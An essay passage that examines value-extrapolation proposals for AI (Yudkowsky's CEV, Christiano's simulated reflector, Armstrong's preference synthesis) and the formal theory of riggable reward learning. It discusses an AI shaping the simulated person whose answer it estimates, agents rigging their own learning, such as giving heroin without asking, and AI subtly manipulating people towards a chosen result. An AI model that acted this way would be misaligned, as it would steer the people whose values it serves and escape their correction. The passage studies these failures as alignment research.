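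Yudkowsky changed his mind about these rules before he published the essay, and left both versions in. He had come to fear that if the program needed broad agreement before doing anything large, people would never manage to replace the programmers' first rules with better ones. He therefore made the rules about how much agreement an action needs optional features of a pleasant future, which the initial program might or might not include, but he kept the instruction not to guess.

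### Who chooses the threshold and the paths

To compute spread, the program needs a set of possible paths and a probability for each. It also needs a threshold for agreement before it can act on the result. The father's case, again with invented numbers, shows how much the program's actions depend on these inputs.

If the program shuffles the testimonies at random, the runs split evenly. A programmer might instead simulate the order in which the woman would probably meet these people if left to herself, because in real life that order wouldn't be random. For example, if the care home shows visitors round only by appointment, then in 80% of the runs the last person she talks to might be a relative with a story about a fall. Another programmer might use the same reading list in every run, in which case all the runs would agree, whichever list it was.

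| How the program orders the testimonies | Runs in which the father moves | If it needs 70% agreement | If it needs 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 50% | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |
| The order she would probably meet them in | 80% | Moves him | Leaves it open |
| One list that ends with a fall | 100% | Moves him | Moves him |
| One list that ends with a happy old man | 0% | Keeps him at home | Keeps him at home |

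Each single list produces no spread, even though the lists lead to opposite decisions. Spread reveals path-dependence only if the programmer thinks to vary the path. Yudkowsky does write of working things out both ways where the outcome is uncertain, but his examples are mostly things like quantum randomness and facts the program lacks, and a fixed reading list isn't uncertain to the person who wrote it.

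It is also not obvious which distribution is right. An advantage of the natural order is that it resembles the life she would have led. But it also includes the effects of the care home's appointments system and advertising budget, and a designer trying to keep other people from steering her would want to remove those effects.

Extrapolating many people makes the result more precise, but it depends just as much on the order in which they learn things. Yudkowsky suggests that a program might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of the population would agree on something, even if it couldn't predict any individual. If a million women faced this decision, the program could forecast very accurately that half would move their fathers under the shuffle, and just as accurately that 80% would under the natural order.

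Yudkowsky acknowledges that the programmers make these choices at the start: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". Different starting definitions might develop into different final ones, each optimal by its own standard, and he accepts this as long as people end up somewhere good. He adds that a bird chirping at the programmers' window might affect the outcome as much as anything they intend. His main remedy is to let the program replace itself, so the first version only has to be good enough to work out what procedure people would want instead. This may repair many mistakes, but the first version's threshold determines which replacement it accepts.

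He also lets the programmers search a little for a version that produces agreement, by varying how far the program extrapolates and trying two orders of evaluation. If neither order produces agreement, they should conclude that humanity doesn't want anything in particular. Because the search looks only for agreement, nobody can use it to select an answer they like. But if the two orders produce agreement on different answers, the programmers use the answer from the order they tried first. In *CEV*, an online discussion of the proposal, one contributor argued that agreement becomes harder the further the program extrapolates, and that the program should first combine people's present wishes and then extrapolate only the combination. This would keep the wishes people share now but lose any they would have come to share later.

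Yudkowsky measures the programmers' influence in bits of information. Choosing one of *n* designs conveys log₂ *n* bits. He would allow them about three tries, or 1.6 bits, and thinks they should be very reluctant to go through sixteen, or 4 bits. The measure is neat, but it omits the influence of whoever drew up the list. A programmer who offers three designs that all favour the same outcome has determined the result before anyone chooses.

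As a last check, a trusted person might approve or reject the predicted outcome, but not change it. Yudkowsky's rule is that "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He recognizes that a judge might reject a good future because it was strange. If Americans in 1800 had seen the year 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Ordinary people wouldn't get to check the reasoning, because he thinks a program that argued with them or showed its reasoning would harm them by doing their philosophy for them. This protects them from being talked into things, but it also leaves them no way to find a mistake in the argument.

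### Christiano's simulated person

Christiano's construction needs only one person. The designer specifies a mathematical model of a particular human brain and an imaginary environment in which this person can think for centuries, with vast computing power and no emergencies. The designer then leaves all the moral philosophy to the simulated person by defining the AI's utility function, the rule that scores how good each outcome is, as whatever that person eventually writes down.

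Nobody has to run the simulation, because an AI would estimate what the simulated person would write and pursue that. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to "let *n* be the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)". No computer could count those primes, but *n* has an exact value, and mathematicians can estimate it. The prime number theorem implies that about one in 10³⁰ of the numbers below that limit is prime. Christiano doesn't think the construction adequately solves the problem of controlling AI. He claims only that, as far as he knows, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

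In this design the person mostly steers her own reflection. She decides what to study, in what order, whether to make copies of herself to share the work, and when to stop. No interviewer chooses her next question, and nobody earns a commission on her answer. But the designer still chooses the person, when to record her brain, and what her library contains. If the designer chose the woman with the elderly father, a recording from the week after he fell would start her off with different concerns than one from the week after his birthday party.

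The definition also produces only one answer. If she had opened a different book on the first morning, she might have written a different utility function, and the design includes no way to detect this. A designer could specify a thousand runs with slightly different beginnings and compare them, but would then have to choose a distribution of beginnings and a rule for combining the results. These same choices caused problems for Yudkowsky's program.

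### What can go wrong in the simulation

Some of her early choices may bind her later. Suppose she makes a thousand copies of herself on the first day, when they all agree, and rules that any change of plan needs unanimous consent. After a century the copies no longer agree, but abolishing the rule also needs unanimous consent. Yudkowsky worried, on a larger scale, that people who must compromise on everything would also have to compromise on whether to stop. He preferred to start with a collective procedure because it could later hand decisions to individuals, whereas he saw no way to move from individual decisions to a collective procedure. The simulated person has even more chances to make irreversible choices, because she can edit her own memory and temperament.

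She may also meet an idea that captures her. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes ideas so potent that anyone who considers them is likely to adopt them, and which then make people less willing to change their minds again. A cautious reasoner could send several copies of herself into a locked room to explore a dangerous line of thought, and read their conclusions only if every copy passes a lie-detector test while denying that it has met such an idea. This would catch a copy who knew that an idea had captured her and tried to hide it. A captured copy who sincerely believed her denial would pass, just as she would pass the test of self-ratification.

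Outside the simulation, the AI has to act on guesses about what the person would write. Suppose it thinks she has a 60% chance of ending up ranking safety first and a 40% chance of ranking independence first. Moving the father scores 1 if she ranks safety first and 0 if she ranks independence first, and keeping him at home scores the reverse. An AI that maximises its expected score would move him, because moving him has an expected score of 0.6 and keeping him at home has 0.4. Yudkowsky's program would probably have left the matter open. If the maximising AI could also arrange a trial month at the care home that scored 0.7 under either ranking, it would do that instead. It keeps options open only when it expects that to score best under the finished utility function.

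The AI cannot check these guesses against the real answer, because nobody will ever compute it. It could practise on small cases by predicting what a person will think after a week of study and then checking. Accurate predictions for a week are some evidence that predictions for a month would be accurate, but rather weak evidence for several centuries with a thousand copies. The estimate of the number of primes is trustworthy because it rests on a proven theorem, and no comparable theorem exists for predicting what a person would think.

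The AI might even influence the answer it is trying to estimate. The simulated person will want to know how the AI would interpret her instructions, and with enough computing power she could work out how it behaves. Its behaviour would then affect what she writes, so it would have an incentive to behave in whatever way led her to write instructions that are easy to satisfy. The designer can keep information about the AI out of the simulation at the start, but it is much harder to guarantee that the simulated person won't decide, after two hundred years of careful thought, that it is safe to let that information in.

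To call any of these outcomes a failure, we need a standard other than the simulation's output. The procedure therefore makes more sense as a way to look for good values than as a definition of them.

### Taking small steps

A more cautious approach is to improve the reasoner a little at a time and have each version approve the next change beforehand. This differs from asking people afterwards whether they are glad they changed, because the person giving permission still has the old values. An altruist, for example, would refuse to read a novel that turns people into egoists. The first steps are also easy to approve, since nearly everyone in a crisis would rather have someone rested and safe think about their values than do it themselves.

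Yudkowsky's essay contains a similar idea. A program needs some notion of what makes a person wiser before it can use a wiser person's definition of wisdom. It can work out how someone would define wisdom if they knew more, then how that better-informed person would define it, and so on, while tracking how far the result has moved from the original person.

Even when a person approves every step of their reflection, where they end up can depend on which step is offered first. Jonas is torn between loyalty and honesty and gives each a weight of 0.5. He improves himself by spending a month at a time with people who live by one of these values, and each month raises that value's weight by 0.05. He will approve a month with whichever group lives by the value he currently ranks higher. The two values start out tied, so he accepts the first invitation.

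If loyal people write first, his weight on loyalty rises to 0.55. That gives him a reason to approve a second month with them, which raises the weight to 0.6, and after eight months it is 0.9. If honest people write first, it is 0.1 after eight months. Jonas made no mistake of fact and approved every step by the values he held at the time. Unlike the woman with the elderly father, whose result depended on who spoke last, Jonas ends up with values that depend on who spoke first, because each step makes him more willing to take another in the same direction.

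The original Jonas might well have refused to go from 0.5 to 0.9 in one step, so someone could limit how far he may end up from where he began. With a limit of 0.2, he stops at 0.7 or 0.3, and the two versions of him still disagree about which value comes first. In general, two chains that may each move a distance *D* from the start can end up 2*D* apart. A smaller limit makes the path matter less, but it also restricts what he can learn. Making him alternate between the groups would keep him close to 0.5, as undecided as before.

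So small steps are most useful at the beginning, when the improvements are urgent and uncontroversial. Once Jonas is healthy, safe and well rested, he has to decide how to balance his conflicting values, and no next step is neutral. Even the early steps can favour one part of him over another. For example, a good night's sleep may well make him kinder and less ambitious.

### Reasons for and against expecting convergence

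Much of this would matter less if people's values converged under reflection, and Yudkowsky had some reasons to hope they would. Many disagreements rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, and these should shrink as people learn and think. He also expected kindness to add up in a way hatred does not, because people who love everyone want compatible things, while members of hostile groups each want the other side to lose.

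Forethought accepts that superintelligent advisers could clear up many factual and logical disagreements, but doesn't expect most people to converge. Much of today's agreement concerns things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement may disappear once people have plenty of both and can pursue what they want for its own sake. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views have had little chance to diverge. Any closeness between their views now is no reason to expect them to be close after much more reflection.

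The image assumes much of what it illustrates. In the simplest random walk, the typical distance between two walkers grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as many steps typically leave them ten times as far apart. If arguments also pull them towards the same place, even slightly, the distance eventually stops growing. People disagree about whether there is such a pull.

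The essay has a better argument, which is that reflection would have to settle many separate questions. Two people might both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Someone also has to decide how to reflect, including how much weight to give to intuitions and how much to a simple theory, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far to move from the starting point. If there are no objective moral facts, it is hard to see why people with different starting points would answer all of these questions alike. Even if there are such facts, people may converge on believing them and still not want to act on them.

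These questions about method arise within one life as well as between people. The woman could settle them differently depending on what she read first, so the argument supports the worry about path-dependence. But it relies on Moorhouse and MacAskill's assumption that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as possible, so that small disagreements lose most of the value. The argument is weaker against a program designed only to prevent disasters, which would need far less agreement. Yudkowsky hoped for something like emergency first aid, and people who disagree about the best possible experience may still agree about not turning everyone into paperclips.

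Forethought also expects that each person will one day be able to run billions of simulated reflections, with different starting points and methods. That would be an excellent way to measure how much their conclusions vary, though somebody would still choose the starting points. Many people might ignore the results. For example, someone may buy their partner a birthday present even though they suspect that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would give the money to strangers.

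Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in trade between people who still disagree. One group could have the Milky Way and another the remaining galaxies, and each might get nearly everything it wanted. The woman's informed selves have less to trade, because her father can live in only one place at a time.

### Simulating reflection with language models

Language models can already imitate people, so they might be useful for trying a small version of either design. *ValueSim* (2025) has a model write a backstory for a particular person from their demographic details and their answers to questions about values, then uses the backstory to predict how they would answer other questions. It covers thoughts, feelings and behaviour separately, following theories of personality. This predicts only the values people have now, which is where an extrapolation would have to start.

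The next step could be to tell the simulated person new facts, have the model reason at length on their behalf and record what they conclude, though the model's reasoning may itself change the conclusion. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared the values that language models express when they answer directly with those they express after writing out their reasoning. On average, reasoning raised the score for hedonism by 0.056 and for achievement by 0.047, and lowered the score for power by 0.014. The direction of the shift depended on whether developers had already trained the model to follow human values.

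These are the models' own values, so the result doesn't show that a simulated person would shift in the same way. But it is a reason to distrust a simulation in which the woman reflects and ends up caring more about achievement, since the model might have shifted that way whomever it was imitating. Researchers could simulate the same person with several models, with and without written reasoning, and give her the same facts in different orders. If the models disagreed, researchers would know that the choice of model affected the result, but the models might also agree only because they had all learned the same habits of reasoning.

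## Armstrong's proposal to build values from present judgements

Yudkowsky's and Christiano's designs both depend on a long course of simulated reflection. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a design without one. Version 0.9 of his research agenda describes how an AI could collect the small judgements a person is already disposed to make and combine them into a single utility function. Armstrong worried that people who reflect for a very long time may drift at random until they settle somewhere. He also worried that the more an AI says to someone before recording an answer, the more it can shape that answer.

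### Small comparisons and short questions

Armstrong had earlier helped to prove that an observer can't infer what someone wants from behaviour alone. As he explains in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the observer must also assume something about how rational the person is. Ben's choice of the anchovies could come from a sensible man who likes anchovies, or equally well from a man who hates them and is so irrational that he always picks what he likes least. Watching him shop for another year wouldn't rule out the second explanation.

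Armstrong therefore looks for preferences in people's mental models. A partial preference is a comparison that a person makes within a small mental model, where one thing varies and the rest stays the same. Someone going to the cinema may picture the evening with a friend and without, and prefer the first. The picture leaves out nearly all of the universe, so it doesn't give a rule for other occasions. When people knowingly lie about what they want, what they say differs from what they picture, and Armstrong counts the picture as the preference. He admits that this is a choice of definition, which no fact about the brain requires.

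*One-step hypothetical preferences* formalizes a person's judgement between two situations they can picture, *S*₁ and *S*₂, as a number *J*(*S*₁, *S*₂). The number is positive if they think *S*₁ is better, and swapping the two situations reverses its sign. Its size, called the weight, is how strongly they feel, which Armstrong concedes is hard to define. Most pairs have no number because the person has never compared them.

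A person has at most a few of these comparisons in mind at once. To reach the others, Armstrong uses one-step hypotheticals. These are short imagined events, such as a friend's question or something on a background television, that would make the person picture a situation and judge it. Each must be the first such event in the period under study, perhaps a week. The event can raise a new issue, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights, but it can't include a long description that might sway the person. Armstrong regards using these hypotheticals as the smallest possible step towards coherent extrapolated volition.

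The AI would estimate how the person would have reacted to each of these questions if it had come first that week, without asking them all. This completely removes one kind of steering, because the order of the questions can't matter if each is treated as the first.

The woman deciding about her elderly father gave his independence a weight of 0.5. Suppose a one-sentence reminder of the man who flourished at home would move her a tenth of the way to 1, and a one-sentence reminder of the fall would move her a tenth of the way to 0. An AI that imagines each reminder separately gets answers of 0.55 and 0.45, and the average stays between those figures however many reminders it imagines. Hearing twenty reminders of one kind and then twenty of the other could have taken her to 0.11 if those about the fall came last, or 0.89 if those about home did.

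The average still depends on the mix of reminders. If each appears equally often, the average is 0.5, which leaves the decision open. If three in five mention the contented old man, it is 0.51 and her father stays at home. Armstrong's method therefore sharply limits how far a biased choice of questions can shift the average, but a small bias is enough to settle a close decision, and she is most likely to want help with close decisions.

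### The relic in the fire

Keeping a question short can also change the answer. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives an example from the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris. The question is whether ten firefighters should go in to save a supposed piece of the True Cross, if there is a 10% chance that all of them would die.

Someone giving a snap answer might say that no object of merely sentimental value is worth a life. The same person might instead say that millions have worshipped this relic, so it is easily worth ten lives. I expect the answer depends a lot on how the question is worded.

 

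A longer answer might run as follows. The relic is certainly not part of the True Cross, but it is a medieval object with a long history, and millions of people would appreciate it in future. A 10% chance of ten deaths is roughly as bad as one certain death. Firefighters accept such risks, but they are probably young and have many years left to lose. Visitors would still enjoy the cathedral and its other art without the relic. On balance the firefighters should stay out, though they should go in if the risk were lower.

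Someone who stopped at the millions of future admirers might well have sent the firefighters in, so whoever decides where the long version stops can influence the result. But the long version is also better reasoned, because neither snap answer accounts for the 10% risk. A person who relied on one would say the same thing if the risk were one in a million.

Armstrong treats the long answer as a set of partial preferences connected by a line of reasoning, which itself reflects a preference about what to consider and what to ignore. His procedure would take the partial preferences and weigh them itself.

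Even short answers can depend on when and how a question is asked. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines asking someone at various times what they would pay for a small violin. The answers average about 5.5, but they differ between morning, midday and evening, and they change if the questioner accurately calls the violin "handmade". Somebody then has to decide whether the morning or the evening answers better represent the person, and whether the person's liking for handmade things is genuine or temporary. The person's own views on these questions may help, if they have any.

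A real interviewer would get only one or two answers before the questions changed the person's attitude to the violin. Armstrong suggests that an AI could use many other objects to learn how this person reacts to words and times of day, and then correct a single answer about the violin. But nobody could check more than one or two of the AI's estimates about the violin, because the checking would also change the person's attitude. A reader of the post also doubted that the later answers were the distorted ones, because thinking longer usually improves an opinion.

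### Combining the judgements

The procedure first groups similar comparisons and extends them to new situations, so that not wanting to walk down a particular alley becomes a general dislike of violence and theft. It then puts the results on a common scale and adds them up according to their weights:

$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(x)$$

Here *u*ᵢ(*x*) is how well outcome *x* satisfies preference *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that preference's weight. Adding preferences together tends to produce compromises. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play violent online games.

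Armstrong thinks preferences about what sort of person to be are more fragile, so by default he combines them with a smoothed minimum, which scores an outcome roughly by the preference it satisfies least. The choice of rule can settle a conflict between these preferences. Suppose the woman wants to be a devoted daughter and a good doctor. One arrangement scores 9 for being a devoted daughter and 1 for being a good doctor, and another scores 4 for both. Adding the scores favours the first arrangement by 10 to 8, whereas taking the minimum favours the second by 4 to 1. If she has no opinion about which rule to use, the designer's default applies.

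People also have meta-preferences, preferences about their own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous. These rank above ordinary preferences and raise or lower their weights, though a vague wish to fit in need not override a strong love for a particular person. Other meta-preferences concern the procedure, such as a philosopher's wish for simple principles to count for more. Each meta-preference may act only on preferences ranked below it, so the ranking has to be determined somehow.

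The ranking can also determine the result. Suppose the woman strongly wishes to disregard the rules her mother taught her. One of those rules was to reject any principle that would make her disloyal to her family, and another was that old people belong at home. If her wish ranks above the loyalty rule, it cancels both rules, and her father moves. If the loyalty rule ranks higher, it cancels her wish as disloyal, and he stays. Armstrong says he has not solved the problem of meta-preferences that refer to one another in a circle.

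Armstrong aims for an adequate result and doesn't claim that his defaults are uniquely right. He hopes that the many possible versions of the procedure would all avoid disaster, because a strong preference against killing everyone should outweigh any odd combination of minor preferences that favoured it. That hope is reasonable for disasters, but the father's case is harder because neither decision is a disaster, so different versions could easily disagree.

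### A robot that sorts eggs and cubes

In *Full toy model for preference learning* (October 2019), Armstrong worked through the procedure on paper for an invented robot that takes blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt and puts them in bins. He wanted to use an existing machine-learning agent, but couldn't find one whose preferences were both suitably contradictory and easy to inspect.

The example exposed a fault in the default rules. The robot had no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg elsewhere, so the procedure gave the two categories the same average value. This gave eggs at some positions on the belt positive value, which made no sense. Armstrong had given the robot a meta-preference that only the bins should matter, and this happened to remove the problem. For a person with no such meta-preference, the fault would remain.

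The robot's answer also depended on when it was asked. When the robot had a colleague, it said beforehand that it didn't care which of them did the sorting, but halfway through it wanted to avoid falling behind. The procedure could use either answer, depending on the robot's meta-preferences and the defaults.

Armstrong made up the robot's judgements, so the example doesn't test whether an AI could estimate a real person's. He also assumed that machine learning would correctly dismiss differences in phrasing as noise, but in the violin case, a difference in phrasing may have reflected a genuine liking for handmade things.

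One criticism of the whole approach is that it has too many hand-designed parts. Image recognition improved when researchers stopped designing features by hand and let large models learn them. People may also be poor judges of how to combine their own preferences, in which case adding more layers of meta-preferences would make the result less trustworthy. A reader of the robot example pointed out that people struggle to use a scale consistently across very large and very small amounts, often without knowing it. An AI with a fuller model of the person, based on more than answers to questions, might correct for this.

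Armstrong doesn't think a person has a true set of preferences, so even a fuller model would not give the AI one to check its work against. This is why he speaks of synthesising a person's values instead of discovering them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether preferences adequately represent human values. If they don't, even a perfect synthesis would leave out part of what the person values.

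### When the first answers bind the later ones

A utility function has to be consistent, and requiring consistency can make order matter again. In MacIver's example from *Order dependence in preference elicitation*, someone offers you either $100 or a bet that pays $200 if 1,000 logical formulas can all be true together. Finding out whether they can could take far more work than the extra money is worth, so you take the $100.

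Suppose instead that you first get an easier bet, which pays $200 if one particular way of marking the variables true or false makes all the formulas true. You check this fairly quickly, find that it does, and take the $200. If the original offer comes next, you already know that the formulas can be true together, so you take the $200 again.

Now suppose the original offer comes first and your later answers must be consistent with your answer to it. You take the $100 over the original bet. That bet pays whenever the easier one does, so it is at least as good. You must therefore prefer $100 to the easier bet too, and you never do the check that would have won you the extra money. Both sets of answers are consistent, and whoever chose the first question determined which set you gave.

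Armstrong avoids this problem while collecting judgements by letting them contradict one another and reconciling them afterwards. Real people may try to keep their answers consistent from the start. A reader of *One-step hypothetical preferences* asked whether someone might answer the Neanderthal question at random and later stick to that answer to be consistent. Armstrong replied that this was irrelevant because the AI only imagines asking. He is right as long as nobody asks the real person the questions.

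The finished utility function is more worrying because it is supposed to be stable. Whatever the person comes to think later has to fit judgements made in a single week, and that week has much the same effect as MacIver's first question.

### Fixing values too early

Armstrong wants stability because he expects people to gain more control over their own minds, and thinks the disadvantages of inconsistency will then push them towards a utility function anyway. He would rather start with an adequate one than let their values drift. He also distrusts reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises their preferences and principles until they agree. He told the Future of Life Institute that someone with completely flat preferences is already in equilibrium, so aiming for equilibrium risks losing things people care about.

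But people may not have thought well about their values by the week in question. If there are moral facts, locking in today's opinions could stop people from ever acting on those facts. Even if there are none, many people have hardly examined their principles about how to reason, and the procedure uses those principles to weight everything else. The procedure would correct a man's wish to date someone who wouldn't make him happy, but Armstrong accepts that a bigot's utility function would still be bigoted.

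Armstrong has replied that if someone produced a compelling moral theory, he would defer to it, or designers could tell people about it and let it affect their judgements. He would also give less weight to meta-preferences that people hold confidently out of ignorance. These replies would help in the worst cases, but someone would still have to judge which theories are compelling and which people are ignorant. Explaining a moral theory also takes more than one short question.

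A person's own wish to think longer is harder to accommodate. Suppose the woman's firmest principle is to believe whatever a long and careful argument convinces her of. If the procedure follows this principle, it again relies on long arguments, which can be used to steer her. Armstrong therefore accepts conditional preferences only if a short stream of information can satisfy the condition, which excludes hers. This restriction protects her from manipulation by overruling her view of how she should form her values.

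Preferences about unfamiliar lives raise a similar difficulty. *Models of preferences in distant situations* considers using the preferences someone would have once they were living such a life, but an AI could influence these through how it brought the person into that life. The person's present preferences are harder to influence, but they may fit the new life badly, and the person may end up angry at their past self.

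The same thing can happen on a small scale, as when someone who wants apples today wrongly believes that they will want apples tomorrow. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* describes this as a known problem with one-step hypotheticals and a strong reason to assess preferences over time. But an AI that keeps assessing people has more time to influence them. Armstrong relies on separate mathematical work on removing a learner's incentive to exert that influence.

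People might also reject the result because a machine had told them what they really wanted. Armstrong suggests involving them in the construction to make them more willing to accept it. He also suggests that, if designers were confident the result was safe, they might want the AI to subtly manipulate people towards it. This would be deliberate steering, which the procedure was meant to avoid.

### From preferences to concepts

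Armstrong thought it was fairly easy to deal with human values being contradictory, changeable and open to manipulation. He thought the hard part was that they are underdefined, because people have no preferences about situations they have never considered. His later work concentrated on this problem. In the AI safety podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), he describes concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept sensibly when the situation in which people formed it changes. One of his favourite examples is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women.

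By then he was working at Aligned AI, which had published a benchmark for a simple version of the task. A system learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". It is then shown pictures of smiling people with the word "sad". It should detect that the face and the word no longer match and produce a candidate interpretation based on each, rather than guess which one mattered.

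If a system produces several candidate interpretations, a person can choose between them, but the data affect which ones it produces. Armstrong describes a system trained only on pictures of one digit above another, where both digits are zeros or both are ones. People see the top digit and the bottom digit as the features, though every curve of each digit would also work as a feature. If new pictures put a zero above a one, the system learns to distinguish top from bottom. If they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, it learns a different distinction. So whoever supplies the new pictures helps determine which interpretations the person can choose from.

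In the same interview, Armstrong said one could start with people's low-level values and fit them to their meta-preferences, or start with the meta-preferences and extend the low-level values to meet them. He didn't know which would work better, and thought this was more a question for experiment than for theory.

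## An agent that chooses which parent to ask

Armstrong spent several years on the mathematics of learners that can influence what they learn, and set much of it out in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), written with three researchers at DeepMind, an AI company. The paper studies an agent that pursues its goal while still learning what the goal is. If a designer wants to keep correcting an agent as it works, the agent has to learn and act at the same time, and people's answers then help determine how much reward it can get. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that is rewarded when a user correctly enters a secret password, so it has an incentive to tell the user the password while nominally asking for it.

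The main example is a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever that parent says. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so the child scores 10 after choosing banking and 1 after choosing medicine. Both parents answer honestly, but the child may still have a strong reason to ask one rather than the other.

### When adopting a goal counts as learning

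A reward function is a rule that scores everything that happens to an agent. The banker's reward function is *R*_B and the doctor's is *R*_D. A history is a record of what the agent did and what it then observed. The child has four possible histories, since there are two parents to ask and each might say "banker" or "doctor".

Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process, written *ρ*, as any rule that gives each reward function a probability once the history is complete. The child's rule gives *R*_B a probability of 1 if the parent said "banker", and *R*_D a probability of 1 if the parent said "doctor". The definition is broad enough to cover even an agent that writes a goal on a piece of paper, reads it and adopts it.

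A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world fix its result, and the agent's actions can reveal those facts but not alter them. To state this exactly, let *μ* be a possible environment, meaning a complete account of how the world would respond to anything the agent did. Let *η* be a rule that says how probable each reward function is in each environment. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior *ξ*, which is a probability for each environment, and updates it by Bayes' rule. The process is uninfluenceable if there is some *η* for which, after every complete history *h*ₙ,

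$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

The agent's confidence in a reward function is the average of that function's probability across environments, weighted by how likely each environment is given what the agent has seen. The agent's actions affect only these weights, by gathering evidence about which environment it is in.

A process is unriggable if the agent can't shift its expected result. Let *e*_ρ(*h*ₙ) be the average of the reward functions after history *h*ₙ, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an agent that thinks *R*_B and *R*_D equally likely has the average ½*R*_B + ½*R*_D. A policy *π* is a rule for choosing actions. The process is unriggable if, from any partial history *h*ₘ, the sum

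$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy. If some policy changes the sum, the process is riggable.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Substituting the first formula into the second leaves an average over environments, weighted by their present probabilities. *π* drops out because someone who updates by Bayes' rule can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction, whatever evidence they look for. Like London and Mohseni's reflection condition, unriggability restricts the average result but not the individual results.

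### One rule, three sets of beliefs

Whether the child's rule counts as learning depends on what the child believes about the parents. The four possible environments are BB, BD, DB and DD, where the first letter is the mother's answer and the second is the father's.

| What the child believes | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
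| BB or DD, equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Certainly BD | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

In the first row, the parents agree, so asking either one reveals which environment the child is in. The rule *η* assigns banking to BB and medicine to DD. In the last row, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, and learns nothing from the answer.

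In the middle row, the child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing a parent, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable. To see why, suppose some rule *η* determined the right career in each environment. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the remaining environments are BB and BD, and the child is certain of banking. So *η* must assign banking to BD with certainty. If the child instead asks the father and hears "doctor", the remaining environments are BD and DD, and the child is certain of medicine. So *η* must also assign medicine to BD with certainty, which is a contradiction. When the parents disagree, no fact determines the right career until the child chooses which parent to ask.

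*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a less technical explanation of these results, gives the general conditions for the example. The mother says "banker" in BB and BD, and the father says it in BB and DB, so the process is unriggable exactly when BD and DB are equally probable. It is uninfluenceable when both have probability zero.

A process that is unriggable but not uninfluenceable is fragile, because almost any new information makes the parents' expected answers differ. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary and now thinks there is an 80% chance that she will say "banker", while the father's chance stays at 50%. Asking the mother now has an expected score of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, compared with 5.5 for asking the father, so a true piece of evidence has given the child a reason to prefer one parent. The definition of unriggable applies to every partial history, so a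 process in which the child might find such a diary was riggable from the start.

Finding a diary would not undermine the process if both parents' answers had a common cause. In the post's example, a ghost has its own opinion about the child's career and will possess whichever parent the child asks. If the child finds the ghost's diary, the chances of each parent giving a particular answer change together.

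### Accepting a penalty to get an easier goal

Suppose the child is certain that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and that the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career follows.

| | Score by the banker's function | Score by the doctor's function |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Asks the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better in both columns. But the child will use the first column after asking the mother and the second after asking the father. So the child compares 9 with 1 and asks the mother.

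Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. It means choosing a policy when another would definitely have done better according to every reward function the process could select. It follows from how the agent values a policy:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n)$$

The agent scores each history by the reward function it would have at the end of that history. The altruist who became an egoist and was glad of it likewise judged the change by the values it produced.

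The same mistake is possible when an AI learns from a person's reactions. Suppose an AI can either give a man heroin or ask him first. If it gives him heroin, he looks ecstatic, and the AI concludes that giving it was worth 5, though asking first would have been worth 7. If it asks, he refuses, and the AI concludes that giving him heroin would have been worth −1 and asking was worth 1. Asking is better under both conclusions. But an AI that scores each action by the conclusion that action leads to gives heroin a 5 and asking a 1, so it gives him heroin without asking.

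Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. Its expected reward function is the same whatever it does, so it cannot steer itself toward one that gives higher rewards. A riggable process need not lead to a sacrifice with its actual reward functions. Without the penalty, for example, the child would lose nothing by asking the mother. But Armstrong and colleagues also prove that for any riggable process, and for no unriggable one, replacing the reward functions while keeping the structure the same can make a sacrifice the agent's best policy.

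The proofs assume finitely many possible actions and observations, and a fixed number of steps. They also assume that the agent knows the relevant probabilities and finds the policy with the highest value. A real system with poor forecasts might miss a chance to rig its learning. It might also influence people by accident, which the theorems don't cover.

### Losing at chess on purpose

Unriggability still permits some strange behaviour. In one example from the paper, an agent is about to play chess. If a coin lands heads, the agent will play white and be rewarded if white wins, and if it lands tails, the same applies to black. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its goal without changing its side, so that it will be rewarded if its opponent wins.

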